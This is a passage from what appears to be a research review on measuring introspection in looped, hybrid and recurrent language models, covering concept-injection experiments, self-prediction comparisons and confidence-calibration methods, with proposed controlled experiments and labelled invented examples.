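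Wang and Reid traced this process using a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In loop 1, the middle layers held only surface associations such as "footwear". In loops 2, 3 and 4, they held "Italy". When Wang and Reid used their lens to project the loop 2 state forward to loop 3, the component for "Italy" fell to about a tenth of its value in the actual loop 3 state, while the vector as a whole kept between 27% and 46% of its size. Loop 3 must have rebuilt the concept, since the projection did not preserve it.

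This rebuilding can undo an intervention. In another experiment, Wang and Reid replaced a concept in the middle of Ouro's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they made the edit in all three of loops 2, 3 and 4, but in only 21% when they edited loop 2 alone, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4.

The single-loop edits failed for different reasons. In the failed trials with an edit in loop 2 alone, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by the end of loop 4 as the original answer returned to first place. After an edit in loop 4 alone, no later loop could undo the change, but the original answer was already well established and the new one reached only rank 11.

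The first problem is even worse for an injected concept such as "bread", because nothing in the text would lead a later loop to produce it again when it recomputes its concepts from the prompt. This could explain why Ouro responded so little when Chen and colleagues injected a concept in an early loop and then let the model continue. It does not fully explain the advantage of the last loop, since editing that loop in the reasoning experiment worked only slightly better than editing loop 2, a difference within the margin of error.

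Huginn has no such word-like boundary and passes its state unchanged from one loop to the next. Once Huginn has worked out an answer, the lens can find it in every later loop. Wang and Reid found that the state depends on the prepared input that every loop receives, although it looks like a memory. When they removed this input halfway through the 16 loops, the median rank of the answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and soon reached chance level.

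Another experiment replaced Huginn's prepared input partway through its loops with that of a prompt differing in one word. Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even with only four loops left, and the old answer faded within about two loops. Huginn therefore keeps recomputing its concepts from the text and retains little from its earlier loops.

This is a serious disadvantage for an injected concept. The experimenter adds the concept to the state but not to the prepared input, so every new loop pulls the state back towards what the text implies. In the reasoning experiment, edits near the end of Huginn's computation worked as well alone as with earlier edits, while edits a few loops earlier had almost no effect. A vector that lasts two loops passes through only eight attention layers, which may be too few to carry it from the instruction to the answer.

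An experimenter could avoid this by adding the concept vector to the prepared input. Huginn would then receive the concept on every loop, as it does the text. If it still could not name the concept, fading would no longer be a good explanation.

### Supervision at every loop

Wang and Reid favour an explanation based on training. Zhu and colleagues attached Ouro's output head, the part that turns a vector into word scores, to the end of every loop and trained it at each one. For every token, the loss was:

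```
loss = p_1 ℓ_1 + p_2 ℓ_2 + … + p_T ℓ_T − β H(p)
```

Here `ℓ_t` is the prediction error if the model stops after loop t, `p_t` is the probability that the exit gate stops it there, and T is the number of loops. The last term, weighted by the constant `β`, rewards a wide spread of exit probabilities `p`, measured by the entropy `H(p)`. This keeps the gate from always stopping at the last loop.

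Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn only on its final output, but chose a random number of loops for each batch, averaging 32. Its output layers were therefore trained on states from many different depths. Wang and Reid call this implicit supervision. They argue that it is enough for a model to express content it has already computed, but that the model needs explicit supervision at every loop to express something new.

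This is plausible, because training of this kind pushes Ouro to turn its state into words at every loop. An injected concept that reaches the end of one loop could pass into the next as a likely word, even if the original vector is not preserved. Huginn's intermediate states correspond much less closely to words. Converting them directly into words gave the correct next token a probability of 0.02 to 0.045, compared with 0.61 to 0.65 for Ouro.

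One weakness of this explanation is that Huginn's developers did train the output after the last step, which is where the researchers read each model's answer. An injection close to the end should therefore benefit from supervision in Huginn too. Supervision in earlier loops can help only if the concept needs those loops to reach the answer. Wang and Reid did not test which loops Ouro needed, since they injected concepts across loops 2 to 4 together, including the last loop. Injecting concepts in each loop separately would test this and allow a direct comparison with Chen and colleagues' grid.

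Supervision is also only one of many differences between the two models:

| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the loop | all 48 | 4 of 8 |
| Loops in training | 8, later 4 | random, 32 on average |
| Training loss | at every loop | at the final output only |
| Input to the loop | text enters once | prepared text enters on every loop |
| Starting state | the text | random numbers |
| Training text | 7.7 trillion tokens | 0.8 trillion tokens |

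The amount of training alone could matter a great deal. Without any intervention, Ouro answered 66% of the questions in the reasoning experiment correctly, and Huginn answered 44%. A model that often fails to use its own concepts correctly may also handle an injected one poorly. Wang and Reid acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations by comparing two released models that differ in supervision, input and training recipe.

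### Does the injection write straight to the output?

A simpler explanation is that the injection pushes the concept word into the answer without any self-monitoring. Lindsey's fourth criterion excludes such cases by requiring the model to register its state as a thought before or while reporting it. In Claude Opus 4.1, injections in layers beyond the best one sometimes made the model mention the concept without recognising an injected thought.

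The last loop comes very late in the model's computation. If Chen and colleagues injected each vector at the layer where they had recorded it, as Lindsey did, the injection in a four-loop run of Ouro-2.6B came after 20%, 45%, 70% or 95% of the 192 steps, depending on the loop. Claude did best with injection about two thirds of the way through, which would correspond to loop 3. Ouro named concepts better only with injection in the last loop, about ten layers before the output, as we would expect if the vector mainly pushed the model towards a word.

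Their detection result fits this account less well. Pushing the model towards the concept word would not obviously make it more likely to say "yes". In Gemma, detection peaked when the concept was injected in the middle layers, while forced identification kept improving as the injection moved towards the last layers. In Ouro, both improved as the injection moved towards the last loop. A late injection might disturb the model enough to weaken its usual denial, or the model might say the concept word first and then infer that someone had injected it. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the "yes" came before the concept word. Chen and colleagues scored the two parts separately and do not mention such a rule.

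The 31% that Wang and Reid found is less likely to come from the vector directly changing the word scores, because they added it only at the instruction tokens. A vector there can affect the scores at the last token only through attention, so Ouro must have moved information about the concept between tokens. A late injection at the answering position would not require this.

Even so, this does not satisfy the fourth criterion. Attention could copy an impulse to say "lightning" forward to the last token, and the model could complete its sentence with that word without representing it as its own thought. Lindsey also simply asked Claude "What are you thinking about?" and considered successes less impressive for this reason.

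Two changes to the test would help separate these possibilities. First, the experimenter could run the control suggested earlier for the Mamba models, making the same injection before a request unrelated to the model's thoughts, such as asking for any common noun. The experimenter could also first ask whether there was an injection at all, include trials without one, and stop the injection before the answer begins.

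### What a controlled training run would vary

Testing the supervision explanation would require training looped models that differ only in where the loss applies. Sharma and Vu (2026) did this in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, using small models of 44 and 129 million parameters. Each model ran its layers four times, and the loss applied either to the last loop alone or to all four. They did not test introspection, but their results complicate any such test.

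The complication is that the residual stream vector can grow very long if it isn't rescaled between loops. Many models rescale the vector to a standard length before computing word scores, so its original length hardly affects the loss. When Sharma and Vu removed the usual rescaling between loops, the vector's length in the 44-million-parameter model reached about 5,700 with a loss on the last loop and about 39,000 with a loss on every loop. When they also removed the rescaling before the output, the length stayed at 15 and 44, respectively.

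An injection of fixed size would therefore differ greatly in relative strength across these models. A vector of length 100 is more than twice as long as a state of length 44, but only about 0.26% as long as a state of length 39,000. This difference in relative strength could change introspection scores even if the supervision had no other effect. The experimenter should set the strength relative to the state at each loop and try several values. Strength also matters in the released models, since doubling it in the reasoning experiment cut Ouro's success rate from 38% to 7%.

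The other differences between Ouro and Huginn can also be separated. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a series of 730-million-parameter models on the same 336 billion tokens, moving from Ouro's design to Huginn's one step at a time. They first restricted the loop to the middle layers, then fed the prepared input back on every loop, and finally started the loop from random numbers. Each model stored 28 layers and ran 112 layer steps per token.

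With training matched in this way, the complete Huginn design beat the Ouro design on all ten benchmarks, so the released Huginn's weaker general performance is probably due to its training rather than its design. Huang and colleagues did not vary supervision or test introspection, so their series lacks the most important comparison here, which is introspection under different kinds of supervision.

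An experiment could combine the two approaches in four models. Two would be trained with a loss on every loop and two with a loss only on the last. In each pair, one model would receive the prepared input again on every loop. If Wang and Reid are right, both models with a loss on every loop should name more injected concepts. If Huginn fails because the repeated input erases the concept, both models without repeated input should name more, whatever their loss. If the injection only makes a particular word more likely in the output, any advantage should shrink when the injection stops before the answer.

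All four would need the same data, tokenizer, number of loops and post-training, including DPO if the test is to measure detection. Two ordinary transformers, with 28 and 112 layers, would show whether looping makes any difference. Huang and colleagues already trained such a pair as reference models. Each design would also need several training runs, because chance differences between runs could easily exceed an effect of a few points.

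Models of 730 million parameters may be too small to detect injections, in which case all of them would score near zero. A first step that needs less compute would be to continue training the released Huginn on the same text with a loss on every loop, and compare it with a copy given the same extra training with the original loss.

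## How can self-prediction be compared across architectures?

In a self-prediction test, a model and a second model trained on examples of the first model's behaviour both predict some property of the first model's answers. If the first model predicts better, it probably has information about itself that was not in the examples.

### The original experiment

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard version of the test in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a short task, such as completing a sentence or continuing a number sequence, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they described the same task as a hypothetical and asked the model to predict a property of its answer, such as the second character or whether it would be an even number. They asked for a property because a model could reproduce the full answer by ignoring the hypothetical wording and doing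 the task. The model had to reply at once, without writing out any reasoning.

Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour poorly. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on types of task not in those examples. They also fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour.

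| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 12.8 |

Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. More examples did not help GPT-4o much in predicting Llama, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. However, the weaker GPT-3.5 had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 points.

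In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that they had already trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. The model's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so the predictions had at least partly followed the change.

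Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might work out "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones. One forward pass cannot simulate a whole story, so this would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

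Self-simulation gives a model limited privileged access. Singh and colleagues point out that a model uses its hidden states for every task, including ones nobody calls introspective, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Lindsey attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions and does not see it as evidence that the model is aware of its own processing.

### Is a model just most similar to itself?

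Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model may predict another model better the more alike they are. Since every model is most like itself, this would let it predict itself better than another model could in Binder and colleagues' comparison, even without any special access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to separate the effects of similarity and special access using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

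One study measured each model's preference between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The other was the model's answer when asked which sentence was better English. If models introspect, a model's answers should track its own probabilities more closely than they track the probabilities of a very similar model.

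Song, Mahowald and Hu found that similar models predicted each other better, but once they controlled for similarity, a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. The correlation between stated and direct preferences was also weak, never above 0.25 even within one model. A simpler task, choosing the likelier next word, gave the same result, including on random strings of words, where there was no correct answer that could lead all the models to agree.

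Song, Mahowald and Hu did no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at self-prediction before fine-tuning, so the two findings conflict less directly than they seem to. But Song, Mahowald and Hu's finding does show that a comparison between two dissimilar models cannot establish privileged access without a control for similarity.

In Song and colleagues' sampling temperature experiment, models also had no advantage in judging themselves, and their accuracy was no better than chance. Temperature is a poor choice for comparing architectures, though. As Comșa and Shanahan explain, it acts on the model's final output scores, and the model has no direct access to its value. Information about the setting can reach later computation only through the words the sampler picks, which an outsider can also read. We therefore expect a hybrid or a looped transformer to fail in the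 same way.

### Reporting learned preferences

A model might also be able to report why it makes its choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats that differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height. A random number between −100 and 100 set how much Macbeth cared about each respect. The models were trained on 50 choices per character but were never shown the numbers.

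Plunkett and colleagues used a new set of choices to estimate how heavily the models had learned to weigh each attribute, and separately asked the models to report these weights. The correlation between the reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It was close to zero for the models without fine-tuning, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. Training on examples of correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models.

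These reports are accurate, but the experiment does not test privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching descriptions. Another model trained on the same choices would acquire much the same preferences and could presumably report them as well.

Researchers could still use the method to compare architectures by giving a transformer and a hybrid the same 5,000 choices, checking that both had learned the weights equally well, and comparing the correlations. A difference in the correlations would indicate a difference in introspective accuracy only if it exceeded any difference in the models' general ability to put learned facts into words.

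### Recent attempts to repeat the result

Later studies have reached opposite conclusions, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

The closest repetition of the two-way design is *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026). They collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested which changes to the prompt removed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misjudged the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to predict whether such a change would alter the behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned from 23,944 examples about themselves and the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other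 model did.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. When models estimated how likely a prompt change was to flip an answer, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. However, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

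Other results are positive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models explain their answers, then gave the explanations to a separate model that tried to predict how the original model would behave. The original model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other model families, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from reasoning that was available only to the original model, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning.

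Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe which inputs activate particular directions in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream. On a 100-point scale for accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, Qwen3-8B 70.3 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at most 74.1. But Llama-3-8B, the version before Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0. Llama-3.1-8B therefore shares its advantage with closely related models, much as Song, Mahowald and Hu would predict.

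Li and colleagues, using the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues, also found that models have an advantage in predicting whether removing a hint would change their own answers. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found no advantage on a similar task, where GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would give in to a hint or a challenge slightly better than Llama did (76.5% against 74.5%). Alternatively, a model may have to learn its general habits from the examples before it can use any inside information, and more varied tasks would make that stage longer.

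### Four predictions and a neutral target

Suppose researchers have a transformer T and a hybrid H that they trained on the same data, such as Olmo Hybrid and its transformer counterpart. They record both models' answers to the same prompts and fine-tune four predictors: T on T's behaviour, H on T's, H on H's and T on H's. All four receive the same number of examples on the same prompts. The self-advantage of each model is its accuracy on its own behaviour minus the other model's accuracy on that behaviour:

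```
A_T = acc(T predicts T) − acc(H predicts T)
A_H = acc(H predicts H) − acc(T predicts H)
```

Comparing these two numbers directly would be a mistake. If H is better at this kind of question in general, by g percentage points, this raises `A_H` by g and lowers `A_T` by g. The two changes cancel in the average, so the average can show that the models have some self-advantage, but not which has more.

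To find g, both models can also predict a neutral third model, R, after training on the same examples of its behaviour:

```
g = acc(H predicts R) − acc(T predicts R)
corrected A_T = A_T + g
corrected A_H = A_H − g
```

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the correction works:

| Predictor | Accuracy on T | Accuracy on H | Accuracy on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 50% | 44% | 42% |
| H | 54% | 60% | 52% |

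The hybrid model, H, is better than the transformer, T, at predicting T, R and H itself. The uncorrected self-advantages are 50 − 54 = −4 points for T and 60 − 44 = 16 points for H. H is also 10 points better at predicting R, where neither model has inside information. Correcting for this difference adds 10 points to T's self-advantage and subtracts 10 from H's, which leaves both at 6 points. The hybrid therefore has no more privileged access than the transformer, although the uncorrected figures would look like strong evidence that only the hybrid has any.

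The correction would also remove many differences in memory. If H lost details of long prompts, for example, it would do worse on all three targets, and g would be smaller or negative.

The correction assumes that R is equally unlike T and H. If R were a transformer, T might predict it better simply because they were similar, which would make g too small. Averaging the results from two neutral models, one transformer and one hybrid, would reduce this problem. The correction also assumes that skill adds the same number of points for every target, which fails when one target is much more predictable. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases. Always predicting "no change" would score 95%, leaving almost no room for an advantage. Researchers should choose questions on which such a guess scores about the same for T, H and R.

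A corrected self-advantage combines four accuracies, so it needs a lot of data. If each accuracy is near 50% and comes from n independent test questions, the standard error is about 1/√n. With 1,500 questions, roughly the number Karvonen and colleagues used for each target, the margin of error is about 5 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take nearly 10,000 questions. Asking both predictors the same questions should reduce the margin, because their errors will tend to overlap, but results would also vary between training runs.

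### Models that behave too much alike

Training T and H on the same data removes many rival explanations, but it may also make the models behave so similarly that neither can show an advantage. Suppose the two models would give the same answer to 90% of the test questions, and each can simulate itself perfectly. If H predicts T's answers by simulating itself, it will be right 90% of the time, so T's advantage in predicting itself will be only 10 points. If the simulation worked on half the questions and both models guessed equally well on the rest, the advantage would fall to 5 points.

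Song, Mahowald and Hu included versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. In the grammar test, these versions had such similar sentence preferences that a statistical test could not reliably distinguish the match between two versions from a model's match with itself. A transformer and a hybrid will probably differ more than that, but less than Llama and GPT-4o do. If a model predicted itself better than a close relative predicted it, that would be unusually convincing evidence of introspection, but the absence of such an advantage would mean little, because the relative could be using its own self-knowledge as a good substitute.

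It helps to choose questions that different models are likely to answer differently. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) focuses on a model's arbitrary preferences, where there is no correct answer for two models to share. Researchers could also report results separately for prompts on which T and H answer differently. Fine-grained properties, such as the second character of an answer, are better than coarse ones such as whether a number is even or odd, because two different numbers will match on that about half the time.

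Another solution is to make the models diverge, as in Binder and colleagues' second experiment. After training T and H to predict themselves, researchers would fine-tune both on new behaviour and see which model's predictions followed the change more closely. This compares each model with an earlier version of itself, so it works even if T and H started out almost identical.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test could work in an open model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints and similar cues affected its answers, using explanations of its original behaviour. They also penalised changes in that behaviour, though it still drifted a little. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks, even though it was trained on explanations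 of the old one. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt to another at many layers and positions. Copies that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model they trained without the penalty. The same experiment on a hybrid could also copy its recurrent state, which would show whether the state contributes to both the answer and the explanation.

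### Would architecture matter for this test?

Architecture may matter less for self-prediction than for the other tests. Self-prediction mostly concerns stable dispositions stored in the weights, such as which word a model tends to choose or how much a high ceiling affects its choices. Concept injection, by contrast, tests whether a model can report a state that exists only in the current conversation. The usual self-prediction prompt also puts the hypothetical task right before the question, so a recurrent state has to keep it for only a few tokens.

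*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such reports can depend on weights. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of a model to have different hidden habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained one small set of extra weights that made each copy describe its own habit. On copies held out of this training, Qwen3 models with the extra weights described the habit correctly in 37.7% of cases at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the extra weights, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. A modest difference in size or fine-tuning could easily hide any effect of architecture.

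There is still reason to expect architecture to affect self-prediction. *Me, Myself, and π* attributes models' introspective abilities to a mechanism it calls attention diffusion. If self-prediction depends on attention, a hybrid with attention in only a quarter of its layers might be worse at it.

Looping could help if models simulate themselves, because simulating an answer and then extracting a property from it takes two steps in one forward pass. Ouro's state is close to a word prediction at the end of each loop, so one loop could produce the answer and the next could find its second character. Researchers could best test for this benefit on properties that ordinary models failed to predict, such as the third word of the answer. They could vary the number of loops used for the self-prediction while always using four loops to generate the behaviour being predicted.

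None of these studies compares self-prediction with an outsider's predictions in a model known to be recurrent, hybrid or looped. Karvonen and colleagues came closest when they also trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from the hybrid Qwen3.5 generation, to predict its own behaviour. After training on 40,368 examples, the model was much better at judging which prompt changes would alter its behaviour, including in kinds of conversation the examples did not cover.

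Karvonen and colleagues did not train a second model on the same examples. The only other model they compared with Qwen was Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without any training on Qwen's behaviour and predicted that behaviour about as well as Qwen did. Qwen, a hybrid model, therefore learned to predict itself but showed no sign of privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could fine-tune a large transformer on the same examples and make the missing comparison for one of the four predictions.

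## How can confidence reports be compared across architectures?

Confidence reporting is a narrow kind of self-prediction, in which a model predicts whether its own answer is right. Two problems complicate comparing these reports across architectures such as Mamba, hybrids and looped transformers. Researchers use "confidence" for several quantities, and some of them are not reports. The usual scores also depend on how many questions a model gets right, which tends to differ between architectures.

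### Four kinds of confidence signal

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia. A researcher could measure its confidence in four ways:

- Token probability: the probability that the model gave to "Canberra" when it wrote the answer.
- Stated confidence: the number or phrase that the model gives when the researcher asks how sure it is.
- Judgement of a finished answer: the researcher shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads off the probability of the word "True".
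- Outside probe: a small classifier, trained on the model's hidden states for many right and wrong answers, estimates whether this answer is right.

Only the stated confidence and the judgement are reports, because they are the model's responses to a question about its answer. A token probability is a by-product of generating text, and a probe shows what information a researcher can extract from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists two further methods: training a separate model to predict correctness from the text, and checking how often several sampled answers agree.

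*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt for stated confidence that would suit any architecture. The prompt shows the model a question and its earlier answer, then asks it to choose, without reasoning, one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They had models judge the probability that a finished answer was correct, which they called P(True), and found that larger models were generally better at this. They also trained models to estimate P(IK), for "I know", the probability of answering a question correctly, before seeing any proposed answer. P(IK) usually came from an extra output layer and not from words, so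 it is closer to a probe than to a report.

A model can score well on P(True) without introspecting. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, whether an answer is true is a fact about the world, and their models could not distinguish text they had written from text someone else had supplied. P(IK) is a question about the model, but a model could do well on it by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability with different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting which questions it could answer than which ones the other could. This was an early form of the two-way comparison that Binder and colleagues later used.

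### Calibration error and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

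In this invented example, three models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right:

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B | 100% on 60 answers (all right), 50% on 40 (20 right) | 0 | 0.875 | 0.10 |
| C | 70% on the same 60, 20% on the same 40 | 0.30 | 0.875 | 0.19 |

Model A's confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Model C's confidence ranks its answers as well as Model B's does, but is always too low. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor separation of right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

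A model could do well on all three measures without any self-knowledge. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty with ten answers each. An estimator that used each question's difficulty and ignored the answers had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A model's confidence reports therefore demonstrate introspective accuracy only if they are more accurate than the estimates of an outsider who sees the same questions and answers.

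### Correcting for unequal accuracy

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how strongly accuracy affects calibration error. These results are for three Qwen3 transformers that stated their confidence as a number. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.53 | 25% | 66% | 91% |
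| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.58 | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.70 | 63% | 27% | 90% |

If a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the last column gives its average confidence. Average confidence was apparently about 90% for all three models. The largest had by far the lowest calibration error mainly because it got more questions right.

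AUROC avoids this problem, but it depends on which questions a model gets wrong and how it reports its confidence. When confidence came from the models' wording instead of a number, their AUROCs were 0.76, 0.78 and 0.72, with the largest model scoring lowest.

Recurrent and transformer models can differ even more in accuracy. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared them on 20 tests of hallucination, the tendency to produce false or unsupported statements. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, the recurrent FalconMamba scored 0.7% and the similar transformer Falcon scored 17.5%. The hybrid Jamba scored 0.4%, while Mixtral, a transformer of similar size, scored 31.9%. FalconMamba would be almost perfectly calibrated on this test if it reported 1% confidence in every answer.

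These gaps may not come from architecture. The models differ in training, and right answers in the wrong format get no credit on the test, which could explain some of the very low scores. The transformer Pythia, Mamba and a version of RWKV did not show the same pattern. Huang and colleagues suggest that these three had too little training for it to appear. On another test, where the model has to write a new ending to a familiar proverb, FalconMamba did better than Falcon (58.8% against 38.9%).

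One way to correct for unequal accuracy is to compare two models only on questions that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose a transformer and a Mamba model answer the same large set of questions and state their confidence. The researcher draws 300 questions that only the transformer got right and 300 that only Mamba got right. Each model is right on exactly half of these 600 questions, and the researcher calculates each model's AUROC on all of them.

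This selection also cancels out any shared sense of difficulty, because one model is right exactly where the other is wrong. If both models stated the same confidence on every question, their AUROCs would average 0.5. For example, if the transformer's were 0.6, Mamba's would be 0.4. An average clearly above 0.5 therefore means that at least one model's confidence reflects something specific to that model or its answers.

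To find out which model has more of this information, a third model can rate the difficulty of the same questions. Suppose its ratings give an AUROC of 0.60 for the transformer's answers and 0.40 for Mamba's, while the models' own reports give 0.70 and 0.55. The transformer's reports have the higher AUROC, but they improve on the third model's ratings by only 0.10, compared with 0.15 for Mamba's. If the third model also reads each answer, the comparison also removes some of the effect of skill at checking answers.

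Calibration error means little on the questions this method selects, because the selection changes how often each model is right. The method also fails if one model is much weaker, since there may be almost no questions that only the weaker model gets right.

No study appears to have compared the confidence reports of Mamba, RWKV or hybrid models with those of matched transformers. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) covers six translation systems, at least five of them built from LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. Five of the six were overconfident, but the study measured token probabilities rather than confidence reports.

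A comparison of confidence reports across architectures would also have to keep post-training the same. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), reinforcement learning on uncertainty estimates cut one model's calibration error from 42% to 7% without changing its architecture.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

There is no direct evidence for recurrent models, but research on transformers can suggest what to expect from them. A transformer might compute its confidence only when asked, by attending to the question and its answer. Or it might evaluate the answer while generating it, store the result and retrieve it later.

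In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and found that the second account fits better. The model's stated confidence was reasonably good, with a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. They concentrated on the line break token right after the answer and the colon token after which the model states its confidence. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so what the model computes at the line break can't be a response to the confidence question that follows.

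They intervened in several ways:

- Steering: adding a "high confidence" direction at the line break raised the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. At the token right after the line break, it had no effect.
- Swapping: replacing the activations at the line break with those from a trial with the opposite level of confidence moved the rating towards that level. Swaps between trials with similar confidence had less effect.
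- Blocking attention: with a short prompt, stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed the rating in up to 21% of trials. Stopping it from attending to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control did.

Gemma therefore seems to evaluate its answer by the time it reaches the line break, then retrieve that evaluation when it gives a rating. The effects were partial, and Kumaran and colleagues consider this the main route but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in two other transformers, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small.

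The stored evaluation contains more than token probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The confidence report also seems to meet Lindsey's grounding and internality criteria, because changing the internal evaluation changes the rating even when the text stays the same. But Kumaran and colleagues did not test privileged access, and another model reading the same question and answer might evaluate the answer just as well.

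### Predictions for a recurrent state

Gemma computes an evaluation of its answer before it is asked to rate its confidence, so its confidence report is delayed. A Mamba model that did the same would have to carry the evaluation forward in its recurrent state. In one of Kumaran and colleagues' prompts, more than a hundred tokens separated the answer from the rating. Over that distance, a state that retains 99% of its contents at each token would lose more than half of the stored evaluation.

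If this loss matters, adding more neutral text between the answer and the confidence question should lower Mamba's AUROC much more than a transformer's. If showing the answer again just before the question restores Mamba's score, the model probably lost its first evaluation of the answer but can still make a new one.

A recurrent model might still lose little of the information it needs, because a confidence report, like the location of an injection, takes up only a few bits of the state. Ordinary training may also reward a model for retaining whether an answer looked wrong, since that helps it predict whether a correction will follow, but it doesn't reward retaining an injected vector. A recurrent model could therefore do well on confidence reports and badly on delayed injection tests.

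As with an injected concept, a hybrid can cache the evaluation only if an attention layer comes after the layer where the evaluation forms. In Gemma, the evaluation reached the line break and then the colon between about layers 22 and 36, roughly a quarter of the network. The same stretch would contain about four attention layers in Qwen3.6-27B, but might contain only one in the Granite hybrids that have four attention layers in total.

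Researchers could repeat the swapping experiment on Mamba with almost no changes. If they replace the residual stream at the line break with the one from another trial, the layers above will write that trial's evaluation into their states. Swapping the whole recurrent state would be a worse test, because the state also contains the question and the answer, and either could change the rating.

### Rating questions can change the state

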